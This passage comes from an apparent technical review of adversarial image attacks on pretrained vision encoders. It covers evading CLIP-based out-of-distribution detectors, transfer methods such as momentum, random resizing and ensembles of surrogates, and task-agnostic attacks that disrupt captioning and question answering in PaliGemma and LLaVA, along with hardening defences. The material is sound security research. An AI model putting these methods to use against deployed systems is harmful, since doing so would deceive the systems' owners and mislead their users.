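| ImageNet-20, surrogate | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Oxford Pets, unseen model | 77.8 | 69.4 | 79.6 |
| ImageNet-20, unseen model | 94.0 | 82.6 | 71.6 |

On the surrogate, the detector for the class scored almost every noise image higher than almost every real photograph of that class.

The unseen model did better, labelling 77.8% of the images as the chosen breed, but that figure does not account for the detector, MCM. The attack fully succeeds only if an image gets the chosen label and also passes MCM. The share of images that do both is not reported directly, but the published figures put it between 47.2% and 69.4% on Oxford Pets and between 76.6% and 82.6% on ImageNet-20.

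AUROCs of 79.6% and 71.6% mean that real photographs usually still scored higher than noise. Most of the noise passed anyway because the threshold has to be low enough to accept 95% of real photographs. An owner could raise it to block more noise, but this would also reject more real pet photographs.

These images contain some visible structure, but a person would not mistake them for pets. A separate check for whether an image looks like a photograph might catch them easily, but Inkawhich and colleagues did not include one. They also did not start from real photographs, which would be the more useful attack in practice. They leave this to future work and expect the result to depend on how closely the starting image is related to the chosen class.

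### How much depends on the budget and the frozen encoder

A budget of 16/255 is at the upper end of common practice, but the size of the change does not explain the damage by itself, because random noise of the same strength had very little effect on the classifiers. Lee, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection*, likewise found that CLIP-based OOD detectors withstand ordinary image noise but are sensitive to the wording of the class descriptions.

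Smaller budgets weaken the attack. Inkawhich and colleagues plotted the features of ImageNet-20 photographs at several budgets. At 4/255, the altered photographs were still mixed in with the unaltered ones. They formed a completely separate cluster at 8/255 on the surrogate, but only at the full 16/255 on an unseen model. The team nevertheless describes the effect of 8/255 on unseen pet classifiers as devastating. This is consistent with the plots, since an image may lose its correct label well before its features leave the normal range.

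The study gives no evidence about fine-tuned encoders. All four tasks use everyday photographs, so it also gives no evidence about systems that work on medical scans or satellite images. The detectors it tested were simple. Newer detectors for CLIP compare the image with words from outside the task as well as with the task's class names, and they perform better on unaltered images. *OODD* (2025) gives figures for the 1,000-class ImageNet task, with plant and animal photographs from outside those classes as the OOD images. MCM wrongly accepts 30.91% of them, while NegLabel, one of the newer detectors, wrongly accepts 1.91%. The gap is much smaller on images of textures, where MCM accepts 57.77% and NegLabel 43.56%. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) lowers NegLabel's average over four OOD collections from 30.59%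 to 26.92% by choosing the outside words better.

### Attacks aimed directly at the detector

An older result gives reason to doubt that using words for out-of-distribution (OOD) classes would stop an attacker. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (Fort, 2022) attacked a CLIP detector that already used such words. The detector's score was the image's highest similarity to any word for the in-distribution classes, minus its highest similarity to any word for the OOD classes. The task was to tell the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 from the 10 different classes of CIFAR-10. The attack altered 128 CIFAR-10 images so that they scored like CIFAR-100 images.

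The budget was 1/255, a sixteenth of what Inkawhich and colleagues used. The table compares CLIP with three other scores, all computed on a vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's features lie from the nearest class, allowing for how widely features normally spread. Its relative version subtracts the distance to the whole dataset.

| Detector | AUROC before (%) | AUROC at 1/255 (%) |
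|---|---|---|
| CLIP with class words | 94.68 | below 10 |
| Highest class probability | 94.28 | 27.48 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 97.98 | 41.33 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 97.11 | 71.84 |

Fort's attacker had the model's weights and could compute the gradient of the detector's score, whereas Away From Start has to work without knowledge of the score. That extra knowledge probably explains much of the difference in budget. The sample was also small, and the two datasets are hard to tell apart even without an attack.

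Later white-box tests on larger images had the same result. Mirzaei and Mathis (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, attacked CATEX, another CLIP-based detector, with a budget of 4/255. With ImageNet as the ID classes, its average AUROC over five OOD datasets fell from 93.5% to 0.5%.

Encoders trained without text are no safer. In *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, Khan and Krawczyk (2025) attacked a factory inspection system built on a frozen DINOv2 encoder. The system stores the features of every patch in a few pictures of flawless products, and flags a new picture if some of its patches are far from all the stored ones. It is hard to attack with gradients because the nearest stored patch keeps changing as the image changes, so they trained a small network to predict the distance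 and attacked that network instead. With four reference pictures and a budget of 8/255, AUROC on a standard set of products fell from 97.5% to 25.8%, meaning the system usually scored flawless items as more anomalous than damaged ones. This attacker knew a great deal, including where the defects were.

### Hardening the detectors

Mirzaei and Mathis built a detector, AROS, to withstand such attacks. They first train a classifier adversarially on the ID classes. They then create artificial OOD examples by picking points in feature space where ID images would rarely fall. Finally, they add a layer that treats an image's features as the starting position of a moving point. Training gives the layer one resting place for ID points and another for OOD points, so a point that the attacker has displaced slightly should still end up at the right one.

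With CIFAR-10 as the ID classes and CIFAR-100 as OOD, AROS kept an AUROC of 80.1% under an attack at 8/255 that left CATEX with 0.8%. AROS's AUROC fell to 17.6% when Mirzaei and Mathis removed the terms that create the resting places, and to 56.7% when they kept those terms but skipped the adversarial training of the classifier.

This protection comes with lower performance on unaltered images. With ImageNet as the ID classes, AROS averages 79.8% on those images, nearly 14 points below CATEX, and 70.6% under attack at 4/255. The owner also has to train a robust network for each task, which removes the main attraction of a pretrained encoder.

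Khan and Krawczyk leave DINOv2 unchanged and add two steps. The system processes eight slightly shifted copies of each picture and takes the median result, because an adversarial change depends on how it lines up with the encoder's grid of patches. A small network, trained on the same few reference pictures, then moves altered features back towards their normal values. Together these steps raised AUROC under attack from 25.8% to 76.2% without reducing performance on unaltered pictures from that dataset. On two harder sets of products, the defended system reached only 61.8% and 59.4%.

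They also tested an attacker who knows about the defence and computes gradients through it, which lowered AUROC on the first dataset to 67.1%. With a perturbation limit of 16/255, even the ordinary attack lowered it to 67.0%. The defended system is much better than the original, but a factory could hardly rely on it against a real attacker.

A third approach keeps the system as it is and adds a separate detector for adversarial images. An existing OOD score may not be enough, because images made to fool a classifier are hard to spot as outliers, as *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (2024) points out. In *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) measured how well the highest class probability of zero-shot CLIP, essentially the MCM score, separates altered images from originals.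 AUROC ranged from 58% to almost 100%, depending on the dataset, model and attack. These attacks aimed for a wrong label, whereas Away From Start is designed to lower the score, so a high AUROC would mean that it had succeeded.

Their own detector compares each image with a fixed set of general descriptions unrelated to the task. It summarises the pattern of similarities, and how much that pattern shifts when the image is slightly moved or blurred, in 43 numbers. A small network trained on original and altered images then classifies the image as one or the other. When PGD was the only attack used in training, the detector identified four other attacks with AUROCs between 90% and almost 100%. The detector needs four passes through the encoder and takes about 29 milliseconds per image, compared with 6 for the simple score.

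In those results, the attacker ignores the detector. *GeoDetect* (2026) reports that another easily computed signal, the distance between an image's features and those of unaltered images, also detects adversarial images better than MCM does. Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested both ideas against attacks that took the detector into account. Their detector's average AUROC was 79.3% on CIFAR-10 and 83.8% on STL-10, a similar set of larger photographs, while the distance-based detectors averaged between 64.8% and 75.2%.

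## Making perturbations work on models the attacker has not seen

An attacker who cannot get the target's weights has to rely on transfer, and plain PGD transfers poorly. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) made adversarial images on a surrogate, the ImageNet classifier Inception-v3, with a perturbation budget of 16/255, and tested them on its successor, Inception-v4. A single-step attack fooled Inception-v3 72.3% of the time and Inception-v4 28.2% of the time. An attack with ten smaller steps fooled Inception-v3 every time, but Inception-v4 only 22.8% of the time.

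This is overfitting, as when a model learns its training images too closely and then does badly on new ones. Dong and colleagues propose treating the adversarial image as the thing being trained, the surrogates as the training set, and the target model as the test case. Most of the techniques below adapt a known remedy for overfitting. In this section, the success rate of an untargeted attack is the share of altered images that the target model misclassifies after classifying the originals correctly. For a targeted attack, it is the share that the target model gives the attacker's chosen label.

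### Momentum

Plain PGD looks only at the current gradient. Momentum keeps a running total, g, of the gradients so far:

$$g^{t+1} = \mu\, g^{t} + \frac{\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)}{\|\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\|_1}, \qquad x^{t+1} = x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g^{t+1})$$

The division puts gradients from different steps on the same scale, and μ controls how quickly old ones fade. Setting μ = 0 gives plain PGD, while μ = 1, which worked best, counts every past gradient equally. Suppose the scaled gradients for one pixel value over four steps are 3, 2, −1 and 2. Plain PGD moves the value up, up, down and up. With μ = 1, the running totals are 3, 5, 4 and 6, which are all positive, so the value goes up every time.

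Adding momentum raised the attack's success rate on Inception-v4 from 22.8% to 48.8%, and the attack still fooled the surrogate every time. Dong and colleagues argue that different models have similar decision boundaries around an image, but each also has small regions of error that the others lack. Plain PGD easily gets stuck in one of these regions, and momentum helps it escape by keeping its direction steadier.

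They also mention a simpler explanation, that momentum may help partly by making the total change larger within the same budget. With ten steps and a budget of 16, each step moves a pixel value by 1.6. A value that always moves the same way uses the whole budget, but one that goes up six times and down four ends up only 3.2 from where it started. Their tests don't separate the two explanations.

### Random resizing

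Developers often resize, crop or flip training images so that a model can't memorise them. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, do something similar during the attack:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, T(x^{t}; p), y)\right)\right)$$

With probability p, the function T enlarges the 299-pixel image to a random size below 330 pixels and places it at a random position on a black 330-pixel square. Otherwise T leaves the image unchanged. A change that works only at one exact size and position therefore does little to help the attack. Xie and colleagues also tried this because earlier researchers had used the same random resizing as a defence that made many adversarial images harmless.

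The table shows their success rates in percent, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, p = 0.5 and a perturbation budget of 15/255. The last target was trained on adversarial images made with other models.

| Attack | Surrogate | Inception-v4 | ResNet-152 | Adversarially trained Inception-ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 64.6 | 23.5 | 21.7 | 3.6 |
| Many steps | 99.9 | 14.8 | 8.9 | 1.5 |
| Many steps, random resizing | 99.9 | 35.5 | 21.4 | 2.8 |
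| Many steps, momentum | 99.9 | 36.6 | 27.5 | 4.7 |
| Many steps, both | 99.9 | 63.9 | 47.9 | 7.0 |

Combining the two techniques works better than using either alone, which suggests that they correct different faults. Neither works well against the adversarially trained model. Xie and colleagues also tried rotating and flipping the image, but resizing produced the most transferable perturbations.

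However, *The Scissors Effect* (2026) reports that these transformations can make transfer worse when the surrogate is adversarially trained, and that resizing causes most of the decline. Attackers had generally assumed that such transformations help with any surrogate.

### Smoothing the gradient over shifts

Defended models often rely on different parts of an image from ordinary ones. Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, argue that this is why they resist transfer: the attack concentrates on the regions that matter to the surrogate. Their remedy is to find one change that works on many shifted copies of the image:

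$$\max_{\delta \in S}\ \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, L\left(\theta, T_{ij}(x+\delta), y\right)$$

Tᵢⱼ shifts the image by i pixels one way and j the other, and the weights w are smaller for larger shifts. Shifts of up to 10 pixels in each direction would require 441 gradients per step. But a convolutional network reacts in nearly the same way to an object that has moved slightly, so its gradient at a shifted image is nearly the gradient at the original. The attacker can therefore compute one gradient, shift it 441 ways and take the weighted average. This amounts to blurring the gradient with a fixed kernel W, and the step becomes:

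$$x^{t+1} = x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(W * \nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)$$

Blurring the gradient removes the parts that flip sign from one pixel to the next and leaves those that keep the same sign over a wider area. The team's best attack fooled eight defended models 82% of the time on average.

Later results support the claim that smoothing helps mainly against defences. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, ran a momentum attack and a smoothing attack with the same number of surrogates. Average success on four defended models was about 73% with momentum and 84% with smoothing. On two ordinary convolutional networks, both attacks achieved about 90%. On two vision transformers, smoothing did 10 points better on one and a point worse on the other. The transformer results matter because most pretrained encoders are transformers, and the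 shortcut of shifting one gradient relies on a property of convolutional networks.

### Losses on intermediate features

The techniques described so far all raise the loss at the surrogate's output. An attacker can instead disturb the features at an intermediate layer. According to *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023), the first evidence that this improves transfer appeared in 2018.

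Huang, Katsman and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*, use a feature loss to improve an existing adversarial image, x′. They record how far x′ has moved the features at layer l, start again from the original image x, and look for a new image x″ that moves the features further in the same direction:

$$\max_{x''}\ \left(F_l(x'') - F_l(x)\right)\cdot\left(F_l(x') - F_l(x)\right)$$

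Huang and colleagues reason that a perturbation usually transfers better when it causes a larger displacement inside the network. The budget limits only the change to the pixels, and the same pixel budget can produce a small or a very large internal displacement. Suppose, with invented figures, that the existing attack moved two features by (3, 4), and that a new displacement is scored by its dot product with that one. A displacement of (6, 8) scores 50, while (10, 0), which is just as long but points in a different direction, scores 30.

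The choice of layer matters, and an attacker can choose well without access to the target model. The team ran the attack once for each layer and measured the ratio of the disturbance it caused at every layer to the disturbance caused by x′. They then picked the latest layer at which this ratio still peaked, which was the best choice or close to it for the networks they tested.

Weaker starting attacks improved more. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, improving the images made by random resizing lowered Inception-v4's accuracy on them from 50.2% to 26.7%. For images from TAP, an earlier attack that disturbs the features at every layer, accuracy fell from 21.5% to 16.3%. Huang and colleagues used their own implementation of TAP because its code was not public.

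Another method tries to identify which features other models will share. *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2021) measures how strongly each feature affects the score of the correct class, averaged over many randomly distorted copies of the image. Features of the object itself stay important across the copies, while features specific to the surrogate tend to average out. The attack then disrupts the features that remain important.

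Perturbations aimed at the middle of a network can transfer better than those aimed at the end. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) tracked perturbations layer by layer and concluded that those aimed at the classification layer are too specific to one model, while those at the best intermediate layer depend more on the data and the task. This evidence comes from classifiers, whose last layer separates a fixed list of classes. An encoder such as CLIP has no such layer, and attacks like Away From Start already use a feature loss on its final output. These studies don't show whether targeting an earlier layer of the encoder would work better.

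### Attacking several surrogates at once

The standard way to reduce overfitting is to add training data, which here means adding models. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, using five ImageNet networks and 100 images. Untargeted attacks already transferred well from a single surrogate, but targeted ones almost never did, with other networks giving the attacker's chosen label to at most 4% of the images. The team then averaged the class probabilities of four networks, attacked the average, and tested the images on the fifth, which gave the chosen label to between 11% and 46% of them.

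These images were more distorted than those made on a single surrogate, with a typical change per pixel value of about 30 instead of 23. That is well beyond the usual budgets. But the extra distortion does not explain the gain, because Liu and colleagues found that more distortion did not help the single-surrogate attacks.

An attacker can average the surrogate models' losses, their probabilities or their logits, which are the class scores before conversion to probabilities. In the 2017 momentum study, Dong and colleagues compared all three methods using three surrogates and Inception-v3 as the target. Averaging logits succeeded 87.9% of the time, averaging probabilities 83.3% and averaging losses 81.9%, compared with 69.8% for the best single surrogate. Against an adversarially trained Inception-v3, using six surrogates raised success to 40.3%, but two of them were also adversarially trained.

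Encoders have no logits to average, so the attacker can instead average the cosine similarities between the altered image's features and the features the attack pushes them towards or away from.

### How success grows with the number of surrogates

Most ensemble attacks use fewer than five surrogates. In *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) used up to 64, all public image classifiers, from AlexNet to vision transformers. The seven targets, which included Swin, ConvNeXt and ResNeXt models, differed from the surrogates in design.

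The team took 100 images and tried to make each target model label them as a cat, a car, a ship, a deer or a bird. Each attack ran for 40 steps with a perturbation budget of 8/255. They chose surrogates at random in groups of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64. Their attack, SSA-CWA, combines two methods. SSA varies the image's frequencies at random, much as Xie and colleagues vary its size, and CWA coordinates the surrogates. On one Swin model with "car" as the chosen label, replacing ordinary momentum with SSA raised the success rate from 44% to 65%.

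The attack success rate (ASR) followed a simple formula, where T is the number of surrogates:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \alpha \log T + C$$

C sets the starting level and varies with the attack's settings, the target model and the chosen label. The slope α is how fast success rises, and is unrelated here to the step size. For a given label, targets with the same architecture had the same slope.

A logarithm rises by the same amount each time T doubles. Suppose that success is 20% with one surrogate and 80% with 64 (invented figures). Going from 1 to 64 takes six doublings, so each adds ten points:

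| Surrogates | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success (%) | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |

The first ten-point gain took one extra model, and the last took 32. The formula would give 100% at 256 surrogates and an impossible 110% at 512, so the line must flatten before then. In an untargeted test, Liu and colleagues cut the budget to 2/255 because success otherwise quickly reached 100% and stayed there. Yang and colleagues also found that gains slowed beyond 20 surrogates. The straight line is probably the middle of a curve that levels off.

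The fit is good but not exact. The average squared error was between 0.0023 and 0.0040 on a scale from 0 to 1, so individual results were typically five or six percentage points off the line. With few surrogates, success also depended heavily on which ones were drawn.

Images made with the same surrogates also fooled models with defences. As the number of surrogates grew, success rose by more than 20 points against adversarially trained models and by more than 30 against DiffPure, which uses an image generator to remove adversarial changes. Three open chatbots that read images were harder to fool than the classifiers, and success against them rose at widely different rates with more surrogates. Success also rose against commercial chatbots when the surrogates were CLIP encoders, which a later section covers.

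### A theorem that does not explain the law

Liu and colleagues also prove a theorem about large ensembles. Suppose an attacker draws T surrogates independently from a population of models. As T grows, the image that works best on the surrogates approaches the image that works best on the whole population, and the gap in average loss between the two shrinks in proportion to 1/T.

The team admits that the independence assumption does not strictly hold in its experiments, because the surrogates and targets are all public models trained on ImageNet. The surrogates include eight versions of RegNet, seven of VGG and five of ResNet, so the 64 models provide much less evidence than 64 independent models would. Because the targets share training data with the surrogates, transfer may also look easier than it would be against a model trained on private images.

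A second difficulty is that the theorem describes what happens as the number of surrogates, T, grows without limit, and 64 is far too few for it to be useful. For the loss the team used, it puts the expected gap at about D/(2T), where D is the number of pixel values. With 150,528 values and 64 surrogates, that is 1,176, while the losses in the experiments lay roughly between 0 and 10. Liu and colleagues call the theorem a sign of convergence, not a direct explanation of their measurements, so the logarithmic law is an observation about one collection of models.

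### Conflicting gradients

Adding surrogates makes each step less effective at fooling any particular model, even if no two models' gradients point in opposite directions. In 2016, Liu and colleagues found that different models' gradients for the same image were almost at right angles. If T gradients have equal lengths and are all at right angles to one another, the cosine similarity between their average and any one of them is 1/√T, which is 0.5 for four surrogates and 0.125 for 64.

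The scaling study measured the effect with up to 30 surrogates. Under the ordinary momentum attack, the average gradient shrank towards zero as models were added, which Liu and colleagues call complete stagnation. They suspect that the gradients of normally trained models point in largely random directions because those gradients have little to do with what the image shows.

In the team's own tests, the momentum attack still succeeded more often with more surrogates, although it fell behind the better methods, so "stagnation" is too strong as a general description. Yang and colleagues reached a 93.2% success rate with momentum and 20 surrogates, on an easier untargeted task with perturbations of up to 16/255.

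CWA, the method used in the scaling study, visits the surrogates one at a time within each round rather than averaging their gradients directly. It changes the image slightly after each visit, so the next surrogate receives an image that includes the earlier changes. It then uses the total change over the round as the direction for the main step, which favours changes on which the surrogates' gradients agree. SVRE reduces the variation among the surrogates' gradients. Liu and colleagues saw the logarithmic law only with methods of this kind.

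### Fewer surrogates per step

Attacking 64 models at every step is slow and takes a lot of memory. The Selective Ensemble Attack by Yang and colleagues instead picks a few models at random at each step, much as developers train a network on small batches rather than the whole dataset. With four models per step drawn from 20, a ten-step attack uses about 18 different models on average.

They tested it on 1,000 images against eight target models: two convolutional networks, two transformers and four defended models. With momentum and a budget of 16/255, the average success rates were as follows.

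| Surrogates | Models per step | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The same 4 throughout | 4 | 72.6 |
| 4 drawn from 20 at each step | 4 | 88.4 |
| All 20 | 20 | 93.2 |

Random selection closed about three quarters of the gap with a fifth of the computation needed to use all 20 models. It also beat more elaborate ensemble methods that kept the same four models. SVRE reached 79.8% in 36.8 minutes, while random selection took 5.9 minutes. CWA reached 73.2%, hardly better than the plain ensemble, so a method that works well with dozens of surrogates may add little with four.

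The benefit is smaller when the underlying attack is strong. With SSA, four fixed models reached 92.6%, random selection 95.9% and all 20 models 97.7%. A more sophisticated rule for choosing models did slightly worse than random selection. Drawing models without repeats, so that every model was used, worked best. X-Transfer, an attack on CLIP encoders described in the next section, makes surrogate selection part of its method.

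The variety of models in a set matters as well as their number, so an attacker gains little by adding a fifth VGG to four others. Yang and colleagues also compared sets of four models from a single family with a mixed set. On the six targets that belonged to none of these families, the mixed set averaged 71.9%, while the single-family sets ranged from 55.2% for VGG to 69.9% for DenseNet.

### Comparing attacks by running time

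Researchers usually compare transfer attacks after the same number of steps, often 10 for untargeted attacks and 40 for targeted ones. But a step can take many times longer in one attack than in another. Attackers care about total time, so Suya and colleagues instead gave each of 11 attacks 30 minutes per batch of images.

Some attacks ranked differently when given equal time instead of equal numbers of steps. MIDI-FGSM, which combines momentum with random resizing, did slightly worse than SMI-FGSM after the same number of steps, but it ran nearly twice as fast and did better in the same amount of time. With enough steps, its targeted success rate rose from below 20% to nearly 80%, and it reached that rate in less time than a third attack, Admix-FGSM, took to run 40 steps. When newer techniques beat older ones at equal step counts, some of the improvement may therefore come from extra computation.

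Differences between attacks are also hard to see in easy tests. With a large budget and an ordinary target, almost every untargeted attack in the survey succeeded nearly 100% of the time. Against an adversarially trained target, the best and worst success rates differed by as much as 30 percentage points. The attack that did best in most of the hard tests did worse than two others on another adversarially trained model.

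How long an attack should run depends on the target. The attacks fooled the surrogates almost immediately, but success on an ordinary target levelled off only after about 8 to 12 minutes, so an attacker who stopped at the first success on the surrogates would miss much of the possible gain. On an adversarially trained target, success peaked after about ten steps and then fell, even though the loss on the surrogates kept improving. An attacker could hold back one surrogate to judge when to stop, as developers do with held-out data in ordinary training. But if that surrogate were an ordinary classifier, it would have been a poor guide to when the adversarially trained target was most vulnerable.

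## One attack for many tasks and many images

Even an attacker with the right surrogate may not know what task the owner uses the encoder for, or which image the system will receive next. A task-agnostic attack works without knowing the task because it disturbs the features that every task head depends on. A universal perturbation is one fixed change that fools a model on most images, so the attacker can compute it before seeing the next image.

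### Disturbing features without knowing the task

Away From Start already needs no task, because it only pushes an image's features away from where they began. Pulfer and colleagues refined this idea and tried it on many more tasks. Their attack solves:

$$\min_{\delta \in S}\ \cos\left(f(x+\delta)-\mu,\ f(x)-\mu\right)$$

Here f is the encoder, x is the original image and μ is the average of the features over a set of ordinary images. Subtracting μ centres the features. Some encoders give all images features that lie far from zero in roughly the same direction, so any two images have a high cosine similarity. Suppose two images have the features (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their cosine similarity is 0.98. If the average is (10, 0), centring leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose similarity is −1. In practice, centring helped the attack only a little, lowering accuracy under attack by between 0.2 and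 3 percentage points on four encoders.

The attacker also has to choose which features to disturb. A vision transformer outputs one list of numbers for each patch of the image (the patch tokens) and one for the whole image (the class token). An attacker who doesn't know the task can't know which of these the head relies on.

The team compared attacks at equal image quality, measured by the peak signal-to-noise ratio. This is 10 log₁₀(255²/MSE), where MSE is the average squared change per pixel value. Their usual setting, 40 decibels (dB), means a typical change of about 2.6 on the scale from 0 to 255. This is small even for an 8/255 budget, under which changing every value by the full 8 would give about 30 dB.

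The table gives results for two heads on the smallest DINOv2 model. The owner has left this model frozen, and the attacker has a full copy of it. The segmentation score is the overlap between the predicted and correct areas divided by the total area they cover, averaged over classes.

| What the attack disturbs | Classification accuracy (%) | Segmentation score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 96.3 | 81.4 |
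| Class token | 7.9 | 19.2 |
| Patch tokens | 0.1 | 11.6 |
| Both kinds of token | 2.0 | 13.3 |
| The classification head's output | 0.0 | 19.8 |
| The segmentation head's output | 40.6 | 9.2 |

Disturbing the patch tokens did almost as much damage to each task as an attack designed for that task. On the next larger DINOv2 model, it lowered the segmentation score to 7.5%, compared with 8.9% for the attack on the segmentation head. So an attacker who has the encoder gains very little from knowing the head.

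Judging by the same table, the new attack seems less necessary than the team suggests. The attack on the classification head also ruined segmentation, about as thoroughly as the class-token attack did. Only the attack on the segmentation head transferred poorly. An attacker could probably get most of the effect by training any classification head on the public encoder and attacking that.

### Retrieval, captions and Segment Anything

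The attack also degrades image retrieval and zero-shot classification. DINOv2 can find photographs of the same building in a collection, but on the easy version of a standard test, the attack cut the smallest model's average precision from 82.1% to 0.6% and the largest model's from 85.2% to 7.4%. Zero-shot CLIP's accuracy on a version of ImageNet fell from 56.0% to 0.03%.

PaliGemma, a Google model that describes images and answers questions about them, joins a SigLIP image encoder to a much larger language model, Gemma. Pulfer and colleagues attacked only the encoder, without running Gemma. At 40 dB, the attack cut PaliGemma's score on CIDEr, which measures how closely captions match ones people wrote, from 131.4 to 16.4. The model described a picture of three dogs by a fire hydrant as a cat eating a dead mouse.

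Its answers to questions were less affected. Accuracy fell from 95.9% to 76.0% on yes/no questions, from 72.5% to 38.7% on counting questions, and from 76.9% to 41.6% on the rest. A model can get many yes/no questions right by guessing, so the fall to 76.0% is more serious than it looks.

The team also tried the attack on Segment Anything, Meta's model for outlining whatever object a user points to. They disturbed the encoder's patch tokens without using the parts of the model that process the user's click or draw the outline, and the outlines came out wrong. They show this in example images but give no success rate.

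### Attacking every patch at every layer

In those tests the attacker had the exact encoder inside the target. Hu, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *As Firm As Their Foundations*, dropped that assumption. Their attacker has one public CLIP encoder, and the targets are more than 20 models that build on CLIP for segmentation, object detection, captioning and question answering. The attack, Patch Representation Misalignment, compares every patch p at every layer l:

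$$\min_{\delta \in S}\ \sum_{l}\sum_{p}\ \cos\left(f_l^{\,p}(x+\delta),\ f_l^{\,p}(x)\right)$$

Because each patch counts separately, the attack has to disrupt the whole image. That suits an attacker who doesn't know which region the task depends on. The attack used a budget of 8/255, 250 steps and random resizing. The table gives scores for some of the targets. Higher is better, but the scales differ between tasks.

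| Target and its encoder | Task | Unaltered | Surrogate: CLIP ViT-B/16 | Surrogate: CLIP ConvNeXt-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAN, ViT-B | Segmentation | 54.1 | 6.1 | 30.8 |
| FC-CLIP, ConvNeXt-L | Segmentation | 57.0 | 24.8 | 0.9 |
| CORA, ResNet-50 | Detection | 36.8 | 7.1 | 3.4 |
| CapDec, ResNet-50×4 | Captions | 92.4 | 40.6 | 29.7 |
| LLaVA, ViT-L/14 | Captions | 106.9 | 57.0 | 84.7 |
| LLaVA, ViT-L/14 | Questions | 54.1 | 37.6 | 50.2 |

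A surrogate of the same design as the target's encoder usually works best, but a mismatched one still does a lot of harm. An ordinary attack on SAN's own training loss, with full access to the model, reduced its score to 7.1. The attack that used only CLIP did slightly more damage. The images made on SAN's loss also transferred poorly to other models. DeOP, another segmentation model, fell from 48.7 to 37.2 on those images, but to 5.7 on the images made with CLIP.

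Hu and colleagues found that attacking all layers together works better than attacking either the last layer or a single middle one. Pulfer and colleagues compared single layers and found that attacking the last one worked best and attacking the middle ones worked worst. Disturbing the class token at the sixth of twelve layers left accuracy at 91.1%. Earlier advice to attack the middle layers came from studies of classifiers and doesn't seem to hold for these encoders. But the two studies measured different things, since one attacked other models and the other attacked the surrogate itself.

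Question answering again suffered least, with the two models tested keeping 67% of their normal accuracy on average. Hu and colleagues suggest that such models learn shortcuts in language and can often guess an answer from the question's wording. Detectors lost most on kinds of object missing from their own training data, which they can recognise only through what CLIP learned.

CLIP's training seems to matter as well as its architecture. When the team replaced CLIP with a network with the same architecture but trained to classify images, the attack transferred much less well.

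### Redirecting attention

In a transformer, each patch updates its features with a weighted mixture of information from the other patches. These weights are the model's attention. Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025) attack these weights directly in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*. Their loss multiplies each attention weight in the last layer by its original value and adds up the products. Lowering this total moves weight from the patches the model relied on to ones it had ignored. The full attack also pushes the embedding away from its original position.

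Which of the two losses works better depends on the task. With a budget of 2/255, the embedding loss alone fooled a ViT-B/16 classifier on 97.9% of images, and the attention loss alone on 86.4%. The attention loss was more effective against captioning and depth estimation. At 8/255, it reduced the CIDEr score of BLIP-2, another captioning model, from 129.1 to 7.9, while the embedding loss reduced it to 19.4. Silva and colleagues reason that classification needs only an overall impression of the image, while captions and depth depend on how its parts relate.

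The attack hardly transfers. The CLIP transformer used to make the altered photographs failed to rank a correct caption first for 99.1% of them, while a CLIP model with a convolutional encoder failed on 6.4%.

### What fine-tuning changes

The results so far concern encoders used more or less as downloaded. Fine-tuning might protect the owner, and Pulfer and colleagues tested two kinds. Full fine-tuning retrains every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each original weight matrix W and trains a small correction, so the layer uses W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices. If W is 768 by 768, it has 589,824 entries, while B and A together have 12,288 at the rank of 8 used here.

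The attacker computed adversarial images on the original public encoder, and the team tested them on the tuned one. The encoders MAE and MSN also learned without labels, MAE by predicting the hidden parts of images and MSN by matching partly hidden images to the full ones. The table gives accuracy under attack on ten easy ImageNet classes.

| Encoder | Frozen (%) | Low-rank tuning (%) | Full tuning (%) |
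|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.2 | 10.4 | 92.4 |
| MAE | 6.2 | 15.6 | 87.3 |
| MSN | 9.9 | 14.0 | 84.5 |

Low-rank tuning gives almost no protection, which is a problem for owners because the method is popular and takes little compute. Full tuning stopped this attack almost completely. For comparison, the frozen DINOv2 with a linear head gets 90.5% of unaltered images right.

But this test used plain PGD, a weak attack with none of the techniques that help perturbations transfer. An owner who retrains every weight in effect turns the target into a different model, and the team's results on different models show how much the choice of method matters. Among their 18 encoders, adversarial images made on one encoder rarely fooled another at an image quality of 40 dB, and the exceptions followed no clear pattern. Even two sizes of the same model did not reliably share weaknesses. The team then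 lowered the image quality to 32 dB, a typical change of about 6.4 on the 255-point scale, and tried better optimisers. The surrogate was iBOT, a relative of DINOv2.

| Method | MSN accuracy (%) | MAE accuracy (%) | DINOv2 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 85.8 | 71.5 | 90.5 |
| PGD | 75.1 | 49.5 | 85.5 |
| With momentum | 50.5 | 38.3 | 80.0 |
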